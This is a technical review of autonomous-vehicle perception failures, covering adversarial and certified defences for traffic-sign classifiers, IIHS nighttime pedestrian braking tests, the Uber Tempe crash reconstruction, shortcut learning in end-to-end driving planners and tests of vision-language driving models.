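In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) trained sign classifiers to match written descriptions such as "octagonal red sign" as well as the usual labels. They compared this method with nine other defences against shadows, projected light and printed patches. Their method improved results for every combination of attack, network and dataset, by up to 13.2 percentage points, while each of the others worsened results for at least one combination.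 For example, compressing the images improved one network's results against patches by 8.7 points but worsened its results against shadows by 11.8 points.

On German signs, the defence raised that same network's accuracy under patch attack from 50.4% to 54.8%, still far below the almost 100% on unaltered signs. The attacks were computed for other networks and never adapted to the defence, so an attacker who knew about it might do better.

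A certified defence avoids that uncertainty by proving that no attack of a stated kind can succeed. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) used the PatchCleanser method against a single square patch covering 2.4% of the image. The method uses 36 overlapping masks, positioned so that wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. It classifies the image with one mask at a time and, if the answers disagree, with two at a time.

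Suppose the network reads the clean sign correctly under all 666 choices of one or two masks. If an attacker adds a patch, the network still reads the sign correctly when a mask covers the patch, whichever second mask is added. If it misreads the sign under another mask, adding a second mask that covers the patch corrects the answer. This change lets the method recognise and reject the wrong answer, whatever the patch looks like.

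With ordinary training, the guarantee held for only 1.7% to 4.8% of test signs, depending on the network. A mask over the centre can hide the digits of a speed limit, and in one network the guarantee held for none of the 651 speed-limit signs. Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on masked images, which raised the share to between 53.5% and 60.0%. This training lowered accuracy on clean signs by 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points, measured with the defence switched on.

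The result comes from 2,000 test images, digital patches and one training run per setting. The graffiti-like attack on the stop sign used several stickers, so a guarantee for one patch would not cover it. The training may also introduce a new counterintuitive feature. A person who cannot see the digits cannot tell a 30 from an 80, so a network that still can must be using something else, perhaps a visible fragment of a digit or something in the background that happens to appear with that limit in the dataset. An object removal test like the one used for cars and sidewalks could help tell these apart.

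### Chance patterns and deliberate attacks

An engineer applying ISO 21448 cannot write down a triggering condition that no person can see, but can still test a network on patterns that arise by chance by sampling real signs at random from the road. Every photograph of a real sign contains whatever faint patterns the paint, light, lens and sensor produced, so a random sample includes them at their natural rate. If a network reads 30,000 independently sampled signs without an error, its true error rate is below about 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, whatever would have caused the errors. A thousand frames of the same sign count as far fewer than a thousand independent samples.

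This argument holds only while the conditions stay the same. A new sensor, a different windscreen coating or stronger image compression can alter faint patterns in every image at once. Ilyas and colleagues did not test such changes, but they may disrupt features that an invisible alteration can reverse. The effect can be small. When MohajerAnsari and colleagues compressed ordinary images of German signs, accuracy fell by at most 1.8 points. A carmaker should still repeat the test after any change between the lens and the network, even if the images look the same to its engineers.

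An attacker chooses the pattern on a sign, so it doesn't matter how rarely that pattern occurs naturally, and 30,000 ordinary signs are no evidence of safety against it. Developers therefore need a security argument, in which they specify what an attacker can know and change and then show that the car stays safe within those limits. The certified defence has this form, although its limits are narrow. The failure of 28 copied attacks is weaker evidence, because an attacker could buy the car and design an attack specifically for its network. Every car with the same software would then be vulnerable, and passers-by would have little reason to report a sign that still looked like a stop sign.

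Both arguments also have to account for memory. It helps when a car misses a sign in a few frames, but it also preserves a single false reading until the car has passed the supposed sign. Even without an attacker, if a network wrongly detects a speed limit with a probability of 0.1% at each of five opportunities, the driver sees a false limit on about 0.5% of such approaches. A check against a map could catch many of these errors, as well as a fake 5 km/h sign on a motorway, because it does not depend on the features the network uses. In the websites and manuals of the brands they tested, Wang and colleagues found no indication that the cars make such a check.

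## Vehicles that failed to recognise pedestrians

Wang and colleagues could see what four production cars displayed, but had no access to the networks behind the displays. Investigators usually lack the same access when they try to find out why a car did not brake for a pedestrian. Researchers in the United States ran 167 controlled tests on three cars but could not determine why two of them failed to respond to a mannequin in reflective strips. After a test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, however, investigators could follow the software's decisions in steps as short as a tenth of a second because the developer gave them its recordings.

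### A mannequin in reflective strips

*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024) reports the tests on the three cars. Kidd and Spivey work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates the safety of cars sold in the United States. Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians reduces the rate of police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27%, but earlier research found no such benefit at night on unlit roads. Nearly three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in the dark. Kidd and Spivey tested whether street lighting and conspicuous clothing, which help drivers notice pedestrians, also help the braking systems.

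Researchers drove three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, towards a crosswalk at 40 km/h while an adult-sized mannequin crossed from the near or the far side. The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket over black clothes, or black clothes with 3 cm wide reflective strips on the limbs and major joints. Drivers quickly recognise a person from the way such strips move, and road workers wear a similar pattern, though usually on orange or yellow cloth. Light towers provided 0, 10 or 20 lux at the crosswalk, the last being the level the US government recommends. The cars used low beams, except in one extra test with the black outfit.

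The Honda hit the mannequin in 84% of 55 runs and the Mazda in 88% of 59. The Subaru hit it once in 53 runs. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the announcement of the study, lists how much speed the cars lost on average before reaching the mannequin:

| Average speed reduction in the tests by Kidd and Spivey | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White | Black, high beams |
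|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, no street lighting | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% | not tested |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% | not tested |
| Mazda, no street lighting | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% | 68% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% | not tested |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% | not tested |

The Subaru's average speed reduction was 100% in every condition except with the strips at 10 lux, where it was 82%. IIHS writes that the car slowed by more than 80% even in the run with the collision, but it must have slowed by less, because the 82% average includes runs in which it stopped completely. If the figure is a plain average, the car lost at most 64% of its speed in the run with the collision.

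Adding the strips to the black outfit is an intervention test on a whole car. At 20 lux, it took the Mazda from 84% to 0% and the Honda from 39% to 0%. With no street lighting, the Honda did not respond to the black outfit even without the strips. Kidd and Spivey ended a series early when a car repeatedly failed to respond, so each car had roughly a dozen runs with the strips. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain why neither car slowed down in any of them.

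The other differences are harder to interpret. The Honda braked better for white clothes at 10 lux than at 20, and the Mazda at 20 lux braked far better for black than for white. Each figure comes from only a few runs, and Kidd and Spivey carried out no significance tests. Speed reduction also depends heavily on when the car starts braking. A car travelling at 40 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² needs 8.8 m to stop. It loses 84% of its speed if it starts braking 8.6 m before the mannequin, but only 34% if it starts 5 m before. The car covers the 3.6 m between those points in a third of a second, so a system that removed only part of the car's speed may have recognised the mannequin only slightly late.

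### Four explanations for the same result

The cause of the failures with the strips is unknown. Kidd and Spivey suggest that either the hardware is insufficient or the detection algorithms are too brittle. In the announcement, Kidd said that the strips "probably confounded their sensors", but the tests cannot show whether the problem lay in a sensor or in the software behind it, and at least four explanations fit the result.

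The first possible cause is the camera's exposure. Reflective material sends headlight beams back towards the car, so the strips are much brighter than the cloth around them. If the camera darkens the picture to compensate, the black clothing may disappear into the black background, and the network never receives an image of a person. The jacket reflects light from a much larger area, so it should impair detection at least as much. It did in the Honda, but the Mazda lost more than half its speed with the jacket and none with the strips. Exposure could still be the cause in the Mazda if its network can recognise a person from a bright torso alone.

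A learned cue could also explain the failures. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have seen "a segmented form rather than a complete human form". That would fit both a network that relies on an unbroken outline and the finding by Burgert and colleagues that breaking up local shapes harms recognition. Alternatively, a network might have learned to associate bright stripes with barriers and traffic cones. But nobody has published a test of these ideas on either car's software, and Kidd and Spivey do not state that the software uses a neural network.

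The fault might instead arise when the car combines its sensors. Two of the three systems had radar as well as a camera, though Kidd and Spivey do not name them. Cloth strips should hardly change a radar echo, but they might make the camera's estimate of the mannequin's distance differ from the radar's, so that the software treats the two readings as separate objects and relies on neither.

Finally, the network may have recognised the mannequin while a hand-written rule prevented braking. Needless emergency braking is dangerous, so engineers may require a stable detection before the car brakes. Suppose the rule requires the network to recognise a pedestrian in ten consecutive video frames. If the network recognises her in 99% of frames, independently of one another, a given series of ten meets the rule 90% of the time. At 70%, it does so only 3% of the time. To an outside observer, a moderate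 drop in the network's recognition rate would then look like a complete failure to recognise pedestrians.

Four recordings from inside the car would largely separate these explanations. The fault lies in the first column where something goes wrong:

| Explanation | Camera image | Network output | Combined list of objects | Brake command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Body invisible | No pedestrian | No pedestrian | None |
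| Learned cue | Body visible | No pedestrian | No pedestrian | None |
| Sensor combination | Body visible | Pedestrian | No pedestrian | None |
| Braking rule | Body visible | Pedestrian, perhaps intermittently | Pedestrian | Held back |

If the recordings pointed to the network as the cause, engineers would still have to find the feature responsible. They could darken the strips in the recorded images, run the network again and check whether it detected the pedestrian. As a control, they could brighten patches of the same size elsewhere in the images.

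Kidd and Spivey recorded the cars' speed, position and acceleration, and filmed the road and the instrument cluster. Outsiders with that equipment can only narrow down the possible explanations. For example, they could hang the strips on a post beside a mannequin in plain black. If the car ignored that mannequin too, the outline of the body could not be the reason, and exposure would become more likely. They could also sew the same amount of reflective material into one solid panel to test whether the pattern matters. The Subaru's success does not identify the cause, because the car may differ from the other two in its camera, its software or both.

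Each cause would need a different fix. If the training data contains few images of people wearing reflective strips, a carmaker can add more. Extra images would help little if the camera never records the person's body, and not at all if a rule suppresses braking.

### What the recordings showed in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with an experimental driving system built by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses system data and a playback of the sensor recordings, both supplied by Uber, to reconstruct how the system classified her. Radar detected her first, and every later classification came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

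| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
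| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the system recognises an emergency but suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's lane; an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |

The perception system never classified her as a pedestrian, but its classification errors alone do not explain why the car kept going. Lidar detected an object at her position more than five seconds before impact. At a normal walking pace, she moved nearly two metres across the road between 5.2 and 3.8 seconds before impact. A program that only compared her positions over time could have detected that she was crossing.

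Uber's engineers had written rules that made the system discard an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. The system then predicted the object's path from its new class. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to follow that lane, and it assumed that an object classed as "other" would stay where it was. So each time the woman's label changed, the system lost the record of her movement. A wrong label that stayed the same might have been safer for her, because the system could then have used her past movement.

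Once the system recognised the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second because Uber was concerned about false alarms. The delay let the system check the hazard and gave the human operator time to take over. The system would then brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision without decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or increasing its deceleration by more than 5 m/s² each second. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

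The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how fast the car would have hit the pedestrian if it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact. At that point, it was about 22 m from her and travelling at 70 km/h. According to the Tempe police, it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 m. If the brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond, the car would have struck her at about 23 km/h instead of 63 km/h. But Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking.

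The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, rather than the classifier. It also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it.

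After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed and to brake as hard as permitted even when braking could not prevent a collision. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own system was driving. Engineers could make these changes without knowing why the classifier had mistaken a woman for a vehicle.

NTSB's timeline does not show which features produced the labels, or even whether a neural network produced them, because NTSB describes the classifier only by its inputs and outputs. NTSB writes that the system failed to classify the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. If the classifier had learned to expect pedestrians at crosswalks, the crosswalk would be a context cue, like the cars that helped UPerNet find the sidewalk. But engineers might equally have written that expectation into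 the software, and NTSB reports no experiment that placed her at a crosswalk and kept everything else the same.

The woman becomes visible in the video from the car's forward-facing camera only about two seconds before impact, but radar had detected her 3.6 seconds before that. She wore a dark coat, and without the recordings investigators might well have blamed the darkness. Darkness and reflections are also the obvious explanations in the Honda and Mazda cases, but they should be treated with caution because the equivalent recordings are missing.

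Investigators also depended on the developer's help. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists employees of Uber and Volvo as members of the group that handled this part of the inquiry. Complaints from drivers are a much weaker starting point. In May 2023, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints that they had braked with no obstacle ahead. The investigation was still open in November 2026, according to Land Line's article *NHTSA*, which also mentions truckers who blamed false braking in general on guardrails and the shadows of overpasses. MonoDepth treated a dark line on the road as the base of an object, so a camera-based braking system might make the same mistake with a shadow. Without recordings, this remains a guess, and a guardrail could just as well have caused a false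 radar detection.

### The mannequin in the federal rule

In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires automatic emergency braking for vehicles and pedestrians on new cars and light trucks. As National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains, the systems must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake for them at speeds of up to 45 mph (72 km/h). NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year. The industry association Auto Innovators asked a federal court to review the rule in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month.

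Large carmakers have until September 2029 to meet NHTSA's automatic emergency braking mandate. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, dated 24 November 2026, the agency announced a plan to move the deadline to September 2031. Despite the title, the extension is a proposal, and the public has 60 days to comment after its formal publication. NHTSA based the proposal partly on preliminary tests in which 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

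The rule requires cars to be tested with a standard mannequin. The federal regulations, in the copy published by CustomsMobile, define the adult version as a device with "the appearance and radar cross section" of an adult pedestrian. The rule takes specifications for the mannequins from ISO 19206-2, according to a standards database kept by NIST, the US standards institute. Fixing the design makes sense because laboratories could hardly compare their results if each used a different mannequin.

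But a detector can also learn to rely on a fixed mannequin's appearance as a shortcut. Kidd and Spivey warn that such requirements may encourage carmakers to design their algorithms too narrowly. In the standard IIHS test, adult and child mannequins both wear black shirts and blue trousers. The Subaru had earned the highest grade in the IIHS night test, and the Mazda had no rating. The Honda had earned a lower grade of "advanced", yet it did not respond to a mannequin in reflective strips.

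Test designers usually look for scenes that people find difficult. Reflective strips are meant to make a person easier to see, so adding them would seem to make the test easier. Kidd and Spivey recommend varying the mannequin's clothing. Testers could keep the standard outfit for comparison and add outfits that people actually wear at night, including the full orange or yellow gear of road workers, which this study did not test.

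In ISO 21448 terms, the IIHS tests found a triggering condition, reflective strips on black clothing at night, but not the functional insufficiency it activates. A carmaker can add the strips to its test set and keep adjusting the system until the car brakes for them, but unless its engineers also find the cause, they cannot tell which other outfits would have the same effect. The engineers have internal recordings that outsiders lack, and regulators could ask for the four recordings listed above whenever a car fails a test.

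## Driving models that plan without using the camera image

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber's software passed a list of classified objects from one module to the next, and the recordings contained that list. An end-to-end driving model blurs the division between modules because it is trained to turn sensor data into a planned path, with perception learned inside the same network. If training mainly rewards the path, it does little to make the network recognise pedestrians when something else predicts the path equally well.

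UniAD and VAD, two research models from 2023, still have recognisable parts for perception, prediction and planning. They turn images from cameras around the car into a map seen from above, predict how other road users will move, and plan the car's path for the next three seconds. Many such models also receive ego status (the car's own speed, acceleration and steering). In 2023, two teams found that a network given ego status but no camera images could match these models on the usual test.

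### How an open-loop test scores a path

An open-loop test replays a recorded drive. The model receives the sensor data up to a certain moment and plans a path, which the test compares with the path the human driver took. The plan does not affect the recording, so the next sample starts from wherever the human had driven.

The usual recordings come from nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore. Its main score is the path error, the average distance between planned and driven positions:

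e(T) = (1/K) Σ ‖p̂ₖ − pₖ‖

Here p̂ₖ is the planned position at step k, pₖ is the position the human driver reached, and K is the number of steps up to time T. The steps are half a second apart, and the figures below average e(T) over 1, 2 and 3 seconds. Another score, the collision rate, measures how often a box the size of the car, placed at each planned position, overlaps other road users in the recording.

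In a closed-loop test the model controls the car, usually in a simulator, so its steering and braking change what the cameras record next. Simulators do not perfectly reproduce real images or the behaviour of other drivers, so many researchers preferred open-loop tests on real recordings.

### A planner with 21 inputs

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner built without camera or lidar input to find out what the open-loop scores measure. Its inputs are 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. The network has three layers and about 283,000 parameters, tiny by current standards.

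| Inputs in the tests by Zhai and colleagues | Average path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past path | 0.97 m | 0.49% |
| Past path, acceleration | 0.49 m | 0.30% |
| Past path, acceleration, speed | 0.35 m | 0.23% |
| Past path, acceleration, speed, command | 0.29 m | 0.19% |
| VAD-Base (cameras and ego status) | 0.37 m | 0.14% |
| UniAD (cameras) | 1.03 m | 0.31% |

The full version had a path error about 20% lower than that of VAD-Base, the best of the camera-based models. Simple physics explains much of this. A car travelling at 10 m/s and slowing at 0.5 m/s² covers 27.75 m in the next three seconds if the driver keeps braking at the same rate. A planner given only the speed would predict 30 m, while one also given the deceleration would predict the correct distance. Drivers in nuScenes usually do continue as before, because most recordings show cars going more or less straight.

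The command also contains information about the path the model has to predict, because it is set to "left" or "right" if the human driver moved more than 2 m sideways over the following three seconds. Other models in the comparison use the same kind of command, so this does not favour the small network over them, but it makes the test easier than driving.

VAD still had a slightly lower collision rate, at 0.14% compared with 0.19%. Zhai and colleagues calculate that this gap amounts to two or three of the 4,819 test samples. The scoring method is also too coarse to measure such a small difference reliably. It divides the surroundings into 0.5 m squares, and at that resolution about 2% of the human drivers' paths count as collisions, although none of those drivers hit anything.

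Zhai and colleagues call their network an impractical toy that could not drive a real car. Their conclusion is about the test, on which a network with no information about other road users can get an excellent score. The result does not show whether VAD, which receives both camera images and ego status, uses the images.

### Blank images and false speeds

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined that question in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* by changing one input at a time. They first rebuilt the small network without the past path and called it Ego-MLP. A human had driven that path, so it might leak information about the answer. They also scored collisions on a finer grid of 0.1 m and introduced a measure of the share of planned paths that hit a road boundary.

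| Model in the tests by Li and colleagues | Where ego status enters | Average path error | Collision rate | Paths hitting the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Nowhere | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Map and planner | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD-Base | Nowhere | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD-Base | Map only | 0.72 m | 0.54% | 2.72% |
| VAD-Base | Map and planner | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
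| Ego-MLP, no cameras | Planner | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at current speed | Planner | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

Both camera models needed ego status in the planner to come close to Ego-MLP. Without any ego status, they had a larger path error than a rule that continues straight at the current speed. The rule did badly only on the new measure, because a car that never turns soon reaches the edge of the road.

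The intervention test used the version of VAD-Base with ego status in the map and the planner. The detection score in the next table measures how well the model finds objects, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Change to the input of VAD-Base | Average path error | Collision rate | Paths hitting the road edge | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% | 45.5 |
| Snow added to images | 0.45 m | 0.32% | 2.82% | 36.1 |
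| Rain added to images | 0.45 m | 0.29% | 2.89% | 29.1 |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% | 0.0 |
| Speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% | 45.5 |
| Speed reading 1.5 times too high | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% | 45.5 |
| Speed reading zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% | 45.5 |

With blank images, VAD could detect nothing, yet its path error rose by only 9 cm and stayed well below the 0.72 m of the version with working cameras but no ego status in the planner. The cameras had some influence, because blanking them raised the collision rate by about two thirds, from 0.33% to 0.54%, and the share of paths hitting the road edge by half. But the increase in collisions is only about ten samples in a test set of the size that Zhai and colleagues describe.

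The speed readings had a far stronger effect. Any planner has to use speed, so a false reading should be expected to cause errors, though Li and colleagues consider this sensitivity a safety risk in itself. Readings of half and one and a half times the true speed produced almost identical errors, and a reading of zero produced errors about twice as large. This pattern is more informative than the size of the errors, because it would be expected from a planner that multiplies the speed reading by time and places the car at that distance. With a reading of zero, the model planned to stay almost where it was, even though successive images showed the scenery moving past.

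That nearly stationary plan also had the best score for staying on the road, since a car that does not move cannot reach the edge. UniAD's results also show how a single score can mislead. Its standard version adjusts the finished path to avoid other road users, which lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51%. But the adjustment ignored the road, and the share of paths hitting the edge rose from 1.72% to 7.83%.

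The models may ignore the cameras partly because the images add little in most of these scenes. Li and colleagues classify 73.9% of nuScenes as straight driving. They built a simple camera-based planner without ego status, then trained it to recognise the road layout as well. This cut the collision rate in turns from 2.25% to 0.78% but raised it on straight roads from 0.40% to 0.91%. Turns made up only 13% of the test scenes, so the overall rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%, and a developer who went by that average would have removed the part that made turning safer.

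When the simple planner was instead given ego status, training converged very quickly. The network's internal map was then active mainly around and behind the car, rather than ahead of it as before. This fits the account by Geirhos and colleagues, in which a network stops learning once it finds one simple predictor.

### Braking because the brake light is on

Ego status is also a risky cue because it contains the driver's response to the scene. When a driver brakes for a pedestrian, the deceleration appears in the car's data, and a network can use it to predict further braking without detecting the pedestrian. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes this kind of error, in which a network trained to copy an expert treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause.

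In their example, two networks learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One receives a picture of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but only the one with the covered dashboard drives well on the road, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

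Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes once, for 20 consecutive frames. The light responds one frame late, so it is off in the first braking frame and still on in the first frame after the driver releases the pedal. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in those two frames and right in the other 998. A network that recognises pedestrians might well do worse, because drivers do not always start braking at the same moment. Training therefore favours relying on the light, and so would a test on further recordings.

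When the network drives by itself, the light is off at the start, so the network does not brake. The light then stays off, and the car never brakes for anyone. The rule was also wrong about the first braking frame in the recording, but the human driver had already pressed the pedal, so the light was on in every later braking frame.

Causal inference distinguishes two probabilities here. P(brake | light on) is the share of frames with the light on in which the driver brakes, which is 19 out of 20, or 95%. P(brake | do(light on)) is the share in which the driver would brake if an experimenter switched the light on at random moments. The light has no influence on the driver, so this is the overall share of braking frames, 2%. Ordinary training teaches a model the first probability, but safe driving requires the second. De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can work with any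 selection of its inputs, then identifying the selection that contains the true causes by asking an expert or letting the network act.

The dashboard example is an illustration, but they also produced the effect in experiments. In the video game Pong, they printed the player's previous move in a corner of the screen and trained a network to imitate recorded play. The network predicted unseen recordings better than one trained without the printed move, but scored worse when it played. They also reprint results from a driving experiment in the game Grand Theft Auto V, where a network that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that did not. But when it drove, it went only 54% as far and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also had about twice as many collisions, though this figure is uncertain because collisions varied so much between runs.

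Robot arms have a related problem. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a robot on one instruction with the camera in one position and on another instruction with the camera in a second position. When they gave the robot the second instruction with the camera in the first position, it carried out the first instruction.

In nuScenes, the acceleration reading can reveal that the driver is braking, as a brake light does. Suppose a driver at 10 m/s brakes at 2.5 m/s² for a pedestrian and stops after four seconds. At two samples per second, about eight samples fall within the braking, and in nearly all of them the reading already shows that the car is slowing. Only earlier samples test whether the model would have started to brake by itself. An open-loop average mixes these few samples with thousands of others, whereas in a closed-loop test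 the car hits the pedestrian if the model does not start braking.

### Newer tests and a partial remedy

More recent benchmarks score the driving itself instead of the distance from a human driver's path. NAVSIM evaluates the planned path in a simulation in which other road users do not react to the car. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop simulator that reports how often the model completes its task. Tang and colleagues' CausalVAD paper reports results for several models on both benchmarks and on nuScenes.

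| Results reported by Tang and colleagues | Path error on nuScenes | NAVSIM score | Success rate on Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 m | 83.4 | 16.36% |
| VAD | 0.62 m | 81.2 | 16.91% |
| MomAD | 0.98 m | not given | 17.44% |
| CausalVAD | 0.54 m | 87.2 | 19.42% |
| DriveMoE | not given | not given | 48.64% |

MomAD's path error was more than 50% larger than VAD's, yet MomAD succeeded slightly more often in the closed loop. VAD failed in five out of six attempts, which a reader could not have predicted from its path error of 0.62 m. (These errors are not comparable with those in the earlier tables because the model versions differ.) DriveMoE, a model developed for closed-loop driving, did far better but still failed about half the time.

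CausalVAD is an attempt to remove causal confusion during training. It corrects perception for objects that often appear together and applies a similar step to planning. For example, if other cars in the training data brake mostly at intersections, the planner may learn to slow down at every intersection, even empty ones, and to react too slowly when a car brakes elsewhere. To prevent this, one module estimates how much of the description of other road users is predictable from the typical road layout and subtracts a learned share of it. A matching module removes from the description of the road what is predictable from typical traffic.

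Tang and colleagues also falsified the speed reading, as Li and colleagues had done:

| Average path error in the tests by Tang and colleagues | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| True speed | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| Speed reading halved | 3.80 m | 2.84 m |
| Speed reading 1.5 times too high | 4.08 m | 3.26 m |
| Speed reading zero | 6.94 m | 4.80 m |
| Speed reading 100 m/s | 18.31 m | 6.01 m |

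They conclude that CausalVAD relies much less on ego status. The improvement is large for a reading of 100 m/s, which a car would produce only if its sensor had failed. For the other three readings, the added error fell by only a fifth to a third, and a reading of zero still multiplied CausalVAD's path error by nine, about as much as VAD-tiny's. Showing that the model relies less on speed also does not prove that it relies more on the cameras. Repeating the test with blank images would measure that directly, and a model that used its cameras properly should do much worse on them.

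More encouragingly, the path error in turns fell from 1.07 m to 0.69 m, which suggests that the model relies less on going straight by default.

### Driving models that give reasons

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Several research groups have built driving models of this kind, partly because they hope a car that can explain its decisions will be easier to trust and check. Tang and colleagues show one such model, Senna, slowing down safely in a scene where another vehicle cuts in, but its explanation cites a low overpass that posed no problem. Engineers who relied on this explanation would be wrong about which feature the model used.

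One example cannot show how common such explanations are. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve vision-language models on 20,498 question-answer pairs about driving scenes. The questions in its benchmark, DriveBench, cover how other road users are moving, what they will do next and what the car should do. The models answered with clean images, with images degraded in 15 ways (such as by fog, a blocked lens or a camera failure), and with no image.

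Many answers remained plausible without an image, and the scores were comparable to those with clean images. The models seldom mentioned that an image was degraded unless asked. Xie and colleagues attribute the high scores to general knowledge about traffic, hints in the wording of the questions, and weak scoring methods. For example, some questions state which camera shows the object and where it is in the picture, which could help a model guess the object's direction. Common scoring methods compare an answer's wording with a reference text or use another language model to grade it, so a fluent guess can score well.

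Unbalanced answers make the problem even harder to detect. In the dataset on which DriveBench builds, "going straight" was the correct answer to about 78.6% of the questions about the car's own behaviour, so a model that always gave this answer would get that score with or without an image. If a better model scored 82% with the image and always answered "going straight" without it, it would lose only 3.4 points. With three equally common answers, always giving the same one would score 33%. Xie and colleagues therefore rebalanced the answers in DriveBench. They also favoured questions that GPT-4o, then a leading model, could answer correctly from a single image. This ensures that the image contains the answer, but makes the test somewhat easier for models like GPT-4o.

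The models in DriveBench date from January 2025 or earlier. Since then, developers have trained driving models to reason before they act, including about what would have happened under different circumstances. Oh and Lee (2026) tested whether such counterfactual reasoning makes a model respond to the cause of an accident in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*. They trained two versions of each of five open models on accident videos. Both versions had to state whether an accident occurred, describe the scene and choose whether to stop, slow down or keep speed. One version also had to explain, before choosing, how the accident could have been avoided if its cause had been absent.

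The explanations made the models more cautious. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, chose correctly in 45.7% of the cases where stopping was right, up from 21.7%, but in only 45.1% of those where keeping speed was right, down from 59.3%. It also reported accidents more often, without getting better at telling them apart from ordinary traffic. It recognised 75.6% of accidents, up from 60.9%, but only 32.6% of accident-free videos, down from 49.4%. The average of these two rates went from 55% to 54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

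Oh and Lee then masked parts of the video from before the collision and counted how often the decision changed. They masked the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object, or a random patch of background.

| Share of decisions that changed in the tests by Oh and Lee | Cause masked | Other object masked | Background masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-2B | 40.8% | 36.7% | 38.5% |
| InternVL2-2B with counterfactual reasoning | 45.1% | 40.4% | 41.6% |
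| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B with counterfactual reasoning | 52.4% | 54.6% | 51.9% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 43.4% | 39.6% | 41.4% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B with counterfactual reasoning | 50.8% | 51.9% | 51.3% |

People changed their decisions mostly when the cause was masked, whereas the models changed theirs about equally often whatever was masked. A few versions of the models changed their decisions slightly more often when the cause was masked. Training the models to explain the cause did not produce a clear difference between masking it and masking something else.

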